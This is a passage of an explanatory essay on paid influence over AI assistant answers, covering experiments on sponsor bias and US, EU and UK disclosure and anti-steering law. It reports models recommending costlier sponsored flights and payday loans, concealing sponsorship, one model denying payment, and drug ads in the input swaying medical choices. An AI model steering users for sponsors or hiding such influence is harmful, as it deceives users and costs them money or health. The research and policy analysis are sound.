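Wu and colleagues call the missing disclosures "concealment", but nobody had told the models to reveal or hide the sponsorship, so the experiment cannot establish the motive that the word suggests. Either way, the customer is not told about the sponsorship. Claude's results show that a model can resist a sponsor fairly well and still almost never mention that it has one. A company that wants its paid recommendations labelled should therefore have its software add the label rather than rely on the model to do so, since the software already has data on which airlines are paying.

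Some models also promoted services the user did not need. In a third experiment, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt listed three sponsoring study services for the model to promote when it thought this necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok also mentioned a sponsor in 47 percent of its answers and Claude in 25 percent. GPT-5.1 never mentioned one.

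### The same test on twelve models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models. The original study had tested two of them, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 47 percent of the time on average, with a range from 17 to 81 percent, compared with 53 percent for the OpenAI models. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers.

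The researchers' first attempt, which they built from the original paper's description, failed in three ways:

1. The AI model that judged the answers could write only 64 tokens, or word fragments. It used them all on its own reasoning and returned no verdict, so the software recorded sponsored recommendations in only 4.7 percent of cases.
2. Some models put their answer in a data field meant for reasoning, and the software saved a blank reply.
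3. The judge read the model's private reasoning along with its answer. Because the reasoning mentioned sponsors, the judge decided that the model had informed the customer. Undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3 percent, when the original study had led the researchers to expect about 96.

These faults were in the replication, not in Wu and colleagues' study, but an auditor who made the first or third would have wrongly cleared the models. Even in the corrected version, the results depended on the judge. GPT-4o counted 47 percent of the open-weight models' answers as recommending the sponsor, while two other judges counted 65 and 71 percent of the same answers. The exact rates in either study are therefore less certain than the broad pattern.

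One of the reported agreements is also weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues compare their *α* of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Wu and colleagues' original 0.86. The 0.81 is in log-odds and equals a probability of about 69 percent. The 0.86 appears to be a probability already, because Wu and colleagues give 0 for Claude Opus 4.5, which never picked the sponsor in that test. On the same scale, the two results are about 17 percentage points apart.

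The finding about money was more robust. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from between 10 and 15 percent to about 90 percent. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate by only a few percentage points.

#### A request that removed the effect

Maier and colleagues then tested whether the customer could protect herself by adding one of four short requests to her message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsor.

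| What the customer added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

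The customer's request for a table worked best and is easy to remember. It reduced GPT-4o's rate to zero, while an instruction from the website, in the system prompt, to act only for the customer reduced it from 45 to 26 percent.

But the paper's title overstates the table's effect. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The customer had in effect already made the decision, and the model only had to compare two prices. Someone buying an air fryer may care about noise, size and reliability as well as price, and may be asking because she doesn't know how to weigh them. A table also can't include an air fryer that the assistant left out of its search.

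Maier and colleagues conclude that schools should teach people to make such requests. That would help, but a user who doesn't know that her assistant has a sponsor has little reason to ask. Disclosure and self-protection work better together, because a user who sees a notice would know when a comparison is worth requesting.

### Payday loans

The models did worst with sponsors whose product was likely to harm the user. Wu and colleagues had users ask for advice about a money problem, such as rent due in a few days, a broken car or insulin for a younger brother. The system prompt named two payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost, and again included an instruction to promote them when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1 percent of its answers. Each of the other nine models in this test did so at least 60 percent of the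 time, and some did so every time.

Maier and colleagues found that models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 answers from the open-weight group and all 200 from the OpenAI pair. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the software searched for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", and would also have counted answers that warned against them. The researchers checked 30 answers and put the error below 2 percent, but a sample that small can't rule out an error of nearly 10 percent. Even with an error that large, most of the answers would have promoted the loans.

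The researchers make harmful products an exception to their advice on comparison requests, arguing that someone in a financial emergency is in no position to shop around. They tried the four requests only on flights, so they did not test this exception. It is still plausible, because comparing two payday lenders may help someone find the cheaper one, but the better advice might be not to take out a payday loan at all.

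Maier and colleagues consider safety training the only remaining control. Claude's result suggests that training can work, since Claude received the same instruction as the other models. But the company that runs the chatbot can also refuse payday lenders' money. A label naming the lender as a sponsor would be a poor substitute for either, because it would not make the loan cheaper.

### A drug ad that gave no instructions

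In all of these tests, the system prompt asked the model to help the sponsor. But in a medical study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues found that some models favoured an advertiser without any such request. They published the study, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026.

The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 patient cases written by physicians. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a Swiss physician's summary of the study (Jeannot, 2026), the model had to choose one of four drugs for each patient in the main experiment. Sometimes a real drug ad, labelled as paid, came immediately before the case. The ad described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that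 the patient information and drug options stayed the same, so the ad was the only difference.

The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of answers without the ad and 47.6 percent with it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers analysed 258,559 answers across the whole study.

According to Jeannot, the ad raised the rate by more than 20 points in each of Google's three models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's. It had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been among the models least inclined to recommend the more expensive flight, so a model's resistance to a sponsor in one setting does not reliably predict its resistance in another.

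The ads mostly shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments and did not clearly lead them to recommend unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. That makes the risk to patients smaller but the influence harder to spot, because a doctor who checked the answer against clinical guidelines would find nothing wrong. The answer itself usually wouldn't alert her either, since only 29.9 percent of answers mentioned the ad when the models explained their choice in their own words. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated about half of the ad's arguments, compared with a fifth in the other answers.

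The researchers tested only conversations with one question and one ad, and did not examine whether the answers changed what doctors prescribed or patients asked for. They also included the ad as part of the question, which is not how ChatGPT's ads work, as far as OpenAI has described them.

#### What separation has to mean

The effect in the drug study would not break OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers if the model never receives the ad's text. Putting the ad in its own box on the screen does not necessarily keep its text from the model, because the software could still include it in the conversation history. For example, an air fryer ad displayed below one answer could be sent to the model along with the user's next question.

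Labelling ads does not solve this problem either, since the drug ads were labelled. A company also cannot settle the matter by saying that it never tells its model to favour advertisers, because the drug ads contained no such instruction. To support its promise, a company would have to keep ads out of all of the model's input or show by testing that they make no difference. Omar and colleagues recommend both separating promotional material from clinical advice and testing models with and without it.

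Keeping ads separate from answers is harder for assistants that search the web or use other companies' tools, because the ads may come from those sites and tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that supply ads to AI agents through the tools they use. An AI company could truthfully say it had sold no influence over an answer, even if an ad on a page the model read had affected that answer.

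### From test prompts to deployed assistants

The researchers wrote the instructions and inserted the ads themselves, so none of these experiments shows that ChatGPT or any other deployed assistant favours sponsors. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) uses the term "generative advertisements" for answers that a model produces from both the user's question and sponsored information. Wu and colleagues tested that kind of advertising, whereas OpenAI says it sells only ads that do not change the answer.

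The experiments show that one sentence in the system prompt could be enough to break such a promise. A company would not need to retrain its model or pay anyone to write promotional text. A regulator who obtained a system prompt with an instruction to favour certain airlines would have evidence similar to LendEDU's contracts, which promised lenders a ranking. But a company could instead train the preference into the model, which Wu and colleagues did not test, and then there might be no such instruction to find.

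OpenAI's promise covers ChatGPT but not every website that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model. Wu and colleagues' booking site is one such website, and they argue that the website should share responsibility for its assistant's conduct with the model's maker. Customers might be more likely to expect a travel site to promote its partners than to expect this of a general assistant. That could weaken a charge of deception against the site, though few would expect it to recommend the same journey at twice the price.

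Outsiders can test a deployed assistant only imperfectly, because they usually send questions through an API, a connection for software developers, which may not use the same system prompt as the consumer app. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that audits of product recommendations should use the interfaces consumers use. It puts 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to their APIs, and compares the answers.

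Researchers could test for bias towards sponsors by asking the same questions from free ChatGPT accounts that receive ads and from free accounts that have opted out. By a rough calculation, detecting a shift as large as the one in the drug study would take about 240 answers from each group, while a shift of 2 points would take about 9,000. The test would not reveal an instruction that applied to both groups, such as one to favour shops that pay a commission.

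A tester would also need to know how the assistant behaves when nobody is paying for a recommendation. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. An assistant's preference for a well-known air fryer would therefore be weak evidence of a secret deal with its manufacturer.

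The leading models that Wu and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and Omar and colleagues used the versions available in February 2026. By December 2026 the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which none of the experiments included. Newer models will not necessarily do better. In Wu and colleagues' study, the more advanced Claude and Gemini models favoured the customer more than their predecessors did, but the more advanced Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured the sponsor more.

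## Laws on paid AI answers: a US bill and the European rules

No US statute deals specifically with AI answers that someone has paid to influence. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a notice on many of these answers. The European Union already bans hidden payments for a higher place in search results. In November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a further rule for software that buys things on a consumer's behalf.

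### What the US bill would cover

Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, introduced the bill on 24 August 2026 with one co-sponsor, Eleanor Holmes Norton of the District of Columbia. The *Congressional Record* (2026) lists it as H.R. 10146 and shows that it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. No later action is known. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Magaziner will have to reintroduce this one unless both chambers pass it by early January 2027.

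*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose Paid Content* (2026), from Magaziner's office, cites a study in which "almost all" AI models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. This is apparently the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsor more than half the time, so "almost all" slightly overstates the result.

The bill applies to chatbots, AI-written summaries in search engines and similar tools with more than 50,000 monthly users. The duties fall on the company that operates the tool for consumers. A travel site with its own assistant would therefore answer for what the assistant tells customers, while the company that supplied the model would not. The operator must add a notice if a response meets any of four conditions:

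1. Paid mention: the response mentions or recommends a product, service or organisation under a commercial arrangement, whether or not the user asked for a recommendation.
2. Paid influence on general advice: a commercial arrangement has influenced an answer that isn't about products, for example by naming a brand, ranking it or leaving it out.
3. Paid inputs: the tool used a system prompt, a searchable source or fine-tuning data (material for further training of a finished model) that a third party provided or funded under a commercial arrangement.
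4. Affiliate link: the response contains an affiliate link or referral code.

The condition on general advice goes further than most advertising rules. If someone asks how to cook chicken quickly for two, and the answer suggests an air fryer because a manufacturer paid for the suggestion, the operator must disclose the payment.

The condition on paid inputs partly addresses Senator Markey's worry that a manufacturer might pay to have a model trained on material about its products. It covers fine-tuning but doesn't mention the much larger body of text used in a model's initial training. The condition may also be too broad. AI companies pay news publishers to use their articles, so an answer based on those articles draws on a source that a third party provided under a paid deal. Read literally, the bill would require a notice on that answer even though nobody had paid to promote anything.

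The bill probably doesn't cover the ads that ChatGPT shows below its answers, if OpenAI keeps its promise that they don't influence the answers. This gap matters less because OpenAI already labels the ads and Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to them anyway. A sponsored follow-up question of the kind Perplexity tested would probably need a notice, if the question counts as part of the response. The bill would not require a notice on an Instagram ad that Meta chose because of an earlier chat.

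### The notice, the register and the right to ask

The notice must be in plain language, be visible without scrolling, and appear with or before the paid content. It must identify the kind of relationship, such as a paid promotion or an affiliate partnership. If the user saves, exports or shares the conversation, the notice must stay with it. A voice assistant may not use an audio effect that makes the notice easier to miss, such as a drop in volume.

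The duty applies to each response, so the bill also covers the later turns of a conversation, which the FTC's guidance doesn't discuss. A chatbot that promotes the Crispo 4 a second time under a paid arrangement must repeat the notice, but the operator doesn't have to tell the user who paid or whether the payment decided the recommendation. The FTC's order against LendEDU is stricter because it requires the company to disclose how payment influences what it publishes. The words "affiliate partnership" also may not help a user much if she doesn't know what an affiliate is.

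The bill also forbids a tool to "instruct an AI system to deny" a commercial relationship when someone asks directly. The wording is odd because the company, not the tool, usually writes the instructions, but the ban is presumably aimed at the system prompt. It doesn't clearly cover a model that denies being paid without being told to. One participant in Tang and colleagues' experiment complained of such a denial. The bill's ban on presenting sponsored content as "organic AI reasoning" might cover these denials.

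During a conversation, users must be able to ask whether any response in it was subject to a commercial arrangement. The text doesn't explicitly require the answer to be correct, although the heading refers to confirming the arrangement. A model often has no access to information about its operator's deals, so the operator would do better to have its software look up the answer.

The bill would require each operator to keep an internal register, updated in real time, of every third-party arrangement that influences its AI-generated content. That software could then consult the register. The public would not see it, but investigators could demand it and might use it as they used LendEDU's emails and contracts. The weakness is that the operator decides what to include. A company that believes its commissions don't influence its content will leave them out, and whether they do may be the issue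 in dispute.

### Two definitions that don't match

The bill defines a "commercial arrangement" as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or anything else of value that "influences the content of an AI-generated response". A payment that doesn't influence the content is therefore not a commercial arrangement, and only the affiliate-link condition can apply to it. The definition also doesn't require the operator to be a party to the exchange.

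The narrower term "sponsored content" covers responses that mention, recommend or promote a specific product, service or organisation and that result at least partly from an arrangement between the operator and a third party. The term matters mainly for the ban on presenting paid content as organic.

Suppose an air fryer manufacturer pays a chatbot's operator to leave a rival's name out of general cooking advice, and the answer names no brand. The answer needs a notice, because the bill expressly covers omissions in general advice. But it doesn't count as sponsored content, so the ban on presenting sponsored content as organic doesn't apply. Magaziner probably didn't intend this, and the simplest fix would be to use one definition throughout the bill.

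### Three test cases

The two definitions decide what happens in some of the hardest cases.

#### A checkout fee that doesn't affect the ranking

Suppose ChatGPT picks the Crispo 4 on its merits, the user buys it through a built-in checkout, and the shop pays OpenAI a $3.56 fee. The bill probably doesn't require a notice. The fee didn't influence the response, so it doesn't count as a commercial arrangement under the bill, and the response contains no referral code.

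If OpenAI earned the same $3.56 through an affiliate link, it would have to add a notice, even though the user's choice would be the same. An operator could therefore avoid the notice by replacing its links with a checkout fee. Congress could close this gap by extending the affiliate-link condition to any payment that depends on a sale. The real Instant Checkout was less clear-cut. OpenAI considered whether shops offered it when ranking them, so the FTC could argue that the arrangement had influenced the response.

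#### A review funded by commissions

An assistant might read a review site that earns affiliate commissions, recommend the site's top air fryer and cite the review. If the assistant's operator has no deal with the site or any shop, the recommendation is not sponsored content.

Whether it needs a notice is less certain. If commissions affected the site's ranking, and the ranking affected the assistant's answer, then an exchange of money has influenced an AI-generated response, which meets the bill's literal definition of a commercial arrangement. The FTC or a court would probably read the bill more narrowly, since an operator can't know about every payment behind the pages its assistant reads. The literal reading could also require notices on most shopping answers, since GetCited found that most cite at least one commercial page.

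The result changes if the assistant copies the review site's link to the shop, including the site's referral code. The affiliate-link condition doesn't specify whose code it must be, so the operator would need to add a notice even though the commission goes to the reviewer. That seems right for the user, who would learn that the source of the advice could earn a commission.

#### A code added to a typed address

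Brave's conduct in 2020 would fall outside the bill. The bill covers AI tools that accept open-ended input and generate responses that are "not fully predetermined", whereas Brave's browser matched typed addresses against a fixed list. An AI browser that answered "take me to Binance" by displaying a link with its maker's affiliate code would need a notice. If it opened the page instead, the maker's lawyers could argue that a page visit is not a response. The bill was evidently written for advice, and at most incidentally covers software makers that claim referral credit for a decision the user has already made.

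### Enforcement and damages

A violation would count as a breach of an FTC trade regulation rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties for a company's first knowing violation. In the LendEDU case, it could seek them only if the company later violated the order. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, unless a federal case against the same company over the same violation was pending.

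Anyone injured by a violation could sue for their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If the company acted knowingly or wilfully, the court could triple the award. The court would also make the company pay a winning plaintiff's legal costs. A California law on chatbot safety measures, signed in October 2025, similarly lets injured people recover at least $1,000 per violation, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*.

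A fixed sum would help people like Honey's users, who could not connect the commission to a loss of their own. It would also change operators' incentives. An operator that earned $4.45 on each of 10,000 air fryers without showing a notice would take in $44,500 and risk up to $10 million in damages, before any tripling.

A plaintiff would still have to show an injury to collect the sum. The bill gives a claim only to a person who was "injured", and the Supreme Court held in 2021, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, that plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete harm even when Congress has set the damages. Someone who got the air fryer she would have chosen anyway, at the same price, might struggle to show one. The bill also allows suits in state courts, some of which are less demanding.

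The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to write detailed regulations, and the Act would take effect after 12 months. The agency could use the regulations to settle how the Act treats commission-funded reviews, but it could not easily close the checkout gap, which comes from the text of the bill.

### State laws label the AI, not the payment

The bill would let states pass stronger consumer protections, but no state is known to have enacted a law requiring a notice on paid chatbot answers. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so a bill on paid answers may well be pending in some state.

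The closest state laws cover AI in ordinary advertisements. Pennsylvania passed one in October 2026, with fines of up to $3,000 (Stanciuc, *Pennsylvania AI ads law*, 2026). It requires a disclosure when AI-made material misleads people about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of what an ad is selling (MediaPost, *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads*, 2026). New York adopted a law in December 2025 that requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers. In Congress, Senator Brian Schatz and two colleagues introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* in June, which concerns labels on AI-made content.

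None of these would help the person asking about air fryers much. She probably already knows that an AI wrote the answer, but not that someone paid for it.

### What EU law already requires

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's main law against misleading consumers. Its first annex lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Since May 2022, point 11a has banned showing search results without disclosing paid ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. A regulator that proves a violation doesn't have to show that it was likely to mislead anyone or affect a purchase, whereas the FTC has to show both under its deception test.

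According to the preamble of the 2019 directive that added point 11a, a higher commission on each sale can count as indirect payment if it leads to a higher ranking. A site must therefore disclose when it moves an air fryer up the list because the commission is 8 percent instead of 5. This rule doesn't require any disclosure from a site that earns 5 percent on everything and ignores commissions when it ranks products.

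No known ruling addresses whether point 11a applies to chatbots, but it probably does when a chatbot answers a shopping question with a list. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses. A reply that names only the Crispo 4 is harder to call a ranking, although it gives that product about as much prominence as possible.

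Where point 11a doesn't apply, the directive's general ban on misleading omissions may apply instead. It covers traders who hide the commercial purpose of their actions. The regulator must then show that the omission was likely to change a consumer's decision, which is much of the burden of proof the FTC faces.

#### Two newer laws that add little

The Digital Services Act requires more detailed advertising labels than Magaziner's bill would. An online platform must mark each ad as an ad, identify the advertiser and whoever paid, and explain the main criteria it used to target the viewer. But the law defines an online platform as a service, such as a social network or marketplace, that stores what its users provide and distributes it to the public. A chatbot's answer comes from the operator's own model and goes to one person, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it.

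A chatbot that searches the web might still count as a search engine. The largest search engines must publish an archive of the ads they show, which would help researchers but would not inform users while they read an answer. An assistant inside a social network is also hard to classify, because the network itself is a platform.

The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and requires developers to mark AI-generated material. It doesn't require anyone to disclose payment. Its ban on manipulative AI applies only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble exempts ordinary lawful advertising. Manipulating someone into buying an overpriced air fryer would not meet that threshold of harm, but manipulating someone who couldn't pay the rent into taking out a ruinous loan would come closer.

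The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as "narrow by design", which is accurate for paid answers. Most of the rules that apply to them come from the older, more general directive.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace that directive with a regulation, which would apply in all 27 member states without national laws to carry it out. The Commission intends to keep the existing list of banned practices, including point 11a. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the change would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

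The rule most relevant to AI assistants is Article 26, on software that can make contracts for its user. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains how it would work. On first use, the consumer chooses whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. But if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose.

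A consumer might tell her agent to reorder coffee filters without asking her whenever they run out. An agent funded by subscriptions could do that. If the provider earns 30 cents from the shop on each order, the agent would have to tell her about the commission and wait for her approval every time. The provider would need to decide whether 30 cents was worth making its product less useful by interrupting her. No US rule or proposal discussed so far attaches that kind of burden to a commission.

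The duty in Article 26 also applies whether or not a payment affected what the agent proposed. Legal 500 reads the article as covering commissions, affiliate fees and sponsored placements. It probably doesn't cover financial services or assistants that only recommend products and can't buy anything. The table applies the bill and two of the European rules to the same three cases.

| Case | US bill | EU ban on hidden paid ranking | Proposed EU rule for agents |
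|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout fee with no effect on ranking | Probably no notice | No notice | Notice and confirmation |
| Commission-funded review, no deal with the operator | Probably no notice | No notice from the assistant | Probably no notice |
| Browser adds its code to a typed address | No notice | No notice | No notice |

Article 11 of the proposal would require human influencers to mark each paid post with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". It defines an influencer partly by a trader's popularity with an audience, so it fits chatbots badly, and the proposal prescribes no equivalent wording for them. Article 10 would forbid any trader to design an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this extends a ban that now applies only to online platforms. Article 10 could cover a chatbot with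 a deliberately inconspicuous label, and it is the rule most likely to cover a browser that secretly adds referral codes.

Few early reactions to the proposal examine Article 26 closely. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. Her objection could apply to the confirmation step, since a consumer who sees the same notice every month may soon approve it without reading it.

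None of this is law yet. On 23 November, the responsible commissioner was still explaining the Commission's plans in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. A year before the proposal appeared, Goodwin thought the text could enter into force by late 2027, in which case the rules would apply from late 2028.

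### The UK

Point 11a took effect after Brexit and never applied in the UK. The UK's own consumer rules changed in April 2025, when the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act was coming into force (Lewis Silkin, *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU*, 2025). The Act's list of practices that are always illegal includes paid editorial content that doesn't disclose the payment, but has no entry for paid search ranking. A regulator would have to treat a hidden payment for ranking as a misleading omission and show that it was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

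That has not stopped the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator. In 2019, under the earlier law, it got Booking.com, Expedia and other hotel sites to agree to tell customers when commissions had affected their search results. A chatbot that ranked hotels by commission would be doing much the same thing as those sites. The new Act also lets the regulator fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

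### Objections to a compulsory label

Some critics think labels don't solve the problem because the advice remains biased. Others accept the aim but doubt that a law requiring labels would be workable.

Most of Magaziner's conditions depend on whether a commission influenced the answer, which is hard to prove. An operator can deny it, and if its model weighs hundreds of factors, even its own engineers may not know whether the model would have chosen the Crispo 4 without the $4.45 commission. The register would help only if the operator had listed the deal.

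The European proposal for agents would avoid this problem by making the duty depend on the payment. An accountant can verify that money changed hands, and nobody has to reconstruct the model's choice. The drawback is that many recommendations would carry a notice even though no payment had affected them. Users may then learn to ignore the notices, or distrust an operator that picked the best product and earned a commission on it. A notice could reduce that distrust by stating that the company earns a commission but its software doesn't use commissions to choose products. An operator that made the second claim falsely would be in the same position as LendEDU.

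Making the duty depend on payment would also help answer the objection that the government would be compelling companies to speak. In the leading US case, *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to state in his advertising that clients who lost might still owe court costs. The required statement must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. A label such as "We earn a commission if you buy this" should easily meet these requirements.

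The bill is more vulnerable to legal challenge where it covers general advice. An operator could dispute that a payment had "influenced" an answer about diet or parenting, but would still have to make a statement about itself that it believed was false. The bill also covers paid mentions of any "entity", which could include a charity or a political campaign, and courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. Congress could limit the bill to products and services and still cover most of what matters to shoppers.

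Smaller companies may object to the cost. The threshold of 50,000 monthly users is low for a website and applies regardless of revenue. A company with no paid deals would have nothing to register, but it would still have to check its answers for referral codes, including any that its assistant copied from other sites. Software could find many of these codes, but not all. The damages are a greater risk than the engineering work, since a company with 60,000 users that overlooked a code in one answer to each of 6,000 people could owe up to $6 million. A grace period for mistakes that a company corrects promptly would reduce this risk better than a higher threshold would, because a small assistant can steer its users as badly as a large one.

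Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission during its consultation that new rules were unnecessary because existing law already dealt with the harms it had in mind. They have a good case for hidden payments in a ranked list, which point 11a bans outright, but a weaker one for an agent that buys without showing its user any list. In the US, a statute would mean the FTC no longer had to prove what users assumed about payment.

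## Rules against steering, and the case for a duty of loyalty

Labeling a recommendation as paid doesn't make it any better. In the flight experiment, a customer who followed the sponsored advice could pay $750 more for much the same trip, with or without a "Sponsored" label. Some critics therefore think that steering itself is wrong, and that the law should forbid it even when the company discloses the payment. The book experiment gives their view some support, since a warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only about 6 percentage points.

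A rule against steering would bar a company from basing its recommendations on payment. A duty of loyalty would go further and require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own throughout the task. US regulators have tried a rule against steering in consumer finance, while a duty of loyalty for software is still mostly a proposal.

### Paid steering as an abusive practice

After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators barred mortgage brokers from steering a borrower to a loan because it paid the broker more, unless the loan was in the borrower's interest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later applied similar reasoning to software in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (29 February 2024), which concerns websites, apps and chatbots that help people choose products such as loans, credit cards and savings accounts.

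Federal law forbids "abusive" practices in consumer finance as well as unfair and deceptive ones. A company can commit abuse by taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on it to act in her interests. The CFPB's argument that a comparison tool can do this has four parts:

1. The law covers the company that runs the tool, for example because it brokers credit or gives financial advice.
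2. Consumers reasonably rely on the tool to act in their interests.
3. The tool steers them to a product because it earns the company more, which often does not serve those interests.
4. The company profits from their misplaced reliance.

The second part does not require a promise like LendEDU's. A company can invite reliance by offering to match people with the "best" or "right" product, or simply by taking on the job of helping them choose. Evidence that users don't realise money affects the rankings also counts. The FTC, by contrast, might have to prove what a company's silence implied. The CFPB also did not have to show the substantial injury that the law requires for an unfair practice.

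The CFPB listed several arrangements that could be abusive. A tool might send people to the lender that pays it the most, or ask for their preferences through a chatbot and then present a "match" chosen because the lender paid. In a subtler example, a lender pays only if the tool generates at least 1,000 applications in 14 days, and on day 13 the tool is still short. If the fee is $20 per application and the tool has generated 990, the last ten bring in the whole $20,000, so each is worth $2,000 to the company. The company then has a much stronger incentive to steer that day's borrowers than a $20 fee suggests.

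#### Whether disclosure would have been a defence

The CFPB's four-part argument against paid steering does not depend on secrecy, so a company could disclose its fees and still break the law if people kept relying on its advice. However, the CFPB did not say that disclosure could never make paid steering legal.

Disclosure could help by making that reliance less likely. The CFPB included paid placements marked "featured" among the potential abuses, but not ads clearly set apart from a tool's results. It noted that people are less likely to mistake such an ad for advice if the tool does not present it as a recommendation. By this reasoning, ChatGPT's separate ad boxes would probably have been acceptable, but a small "Sponsored" tag on a credit card the chatbot recommended might not have been.

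Companies could also keep taking commissions. The CFPB said its concern "may be somewhat mitigated" if a company ignored them when deciding what to show. FedFin's *Consumer-Financial Product Marketing Practices* (2024), an analysis for financial firms, described the circular as "essentially banning" comparison tools unless they were completely objective. That overstates the restriction, given the exception for separate ads and the CFPB's repeated use of "can" rather than "does". FedFin's point about uncertainty was stronger, because a company that gave commissions a little weight among dozens of factors could not tell from the circular whether that was allowed.

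#### The withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, less than 15 months after issuing it, along with 66 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. It also did not think anyone had relied on the documents in a way that justified keeping them.

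The CFPB also complained that many of its past documents had gone beyond the law, but it did not say that this circular had. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, which advises consumers' lawyers, emphasises that the underlying law has not changed and that a court may still find the CFPB's reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). That is correct but of limited comfort to borrowers, because the agency also said it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from withdrawn guidance. The CFPB is not known to have restored the circular since.

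State attorneys general and state regulators can enforce the same federal law, so the argument about reliance is still usable. The law covers only financial products, however, so an assistant would not violate it by steering someone to an overpriced air fryer. Steering someone to a payday loan might violate it if the assistant's maker counted as a broker or adviser.

### New York's questions about AI agents

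In the week of 30 November 2026, Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of the New York State Department of Financial Services, issued a request for information about AI agents that consumers use for their finances. According to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026), the department asked firms to describe the agents' benefits and risks and the safeguards against those risks. Its questions cover the agents' uses, their data and training, the limits on what they can do, and cybersecurity.

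PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the regulators want to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, although none of the headings in their request mentions commissions. The request creates no new duty, but Asrow said the answers would inform the department's future policy.

The department may have trouble acting on what it learns, because it supervises the financial firms it licenses, not AI companies in general. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, the law firm's note on Asrow's June speech, points out that financial regulation does not cover the AI agent itself and that the agent has no legal duty to put the consumer's interests first. The firm expects the department to hold the licensed lender or card issuer responsible instead.

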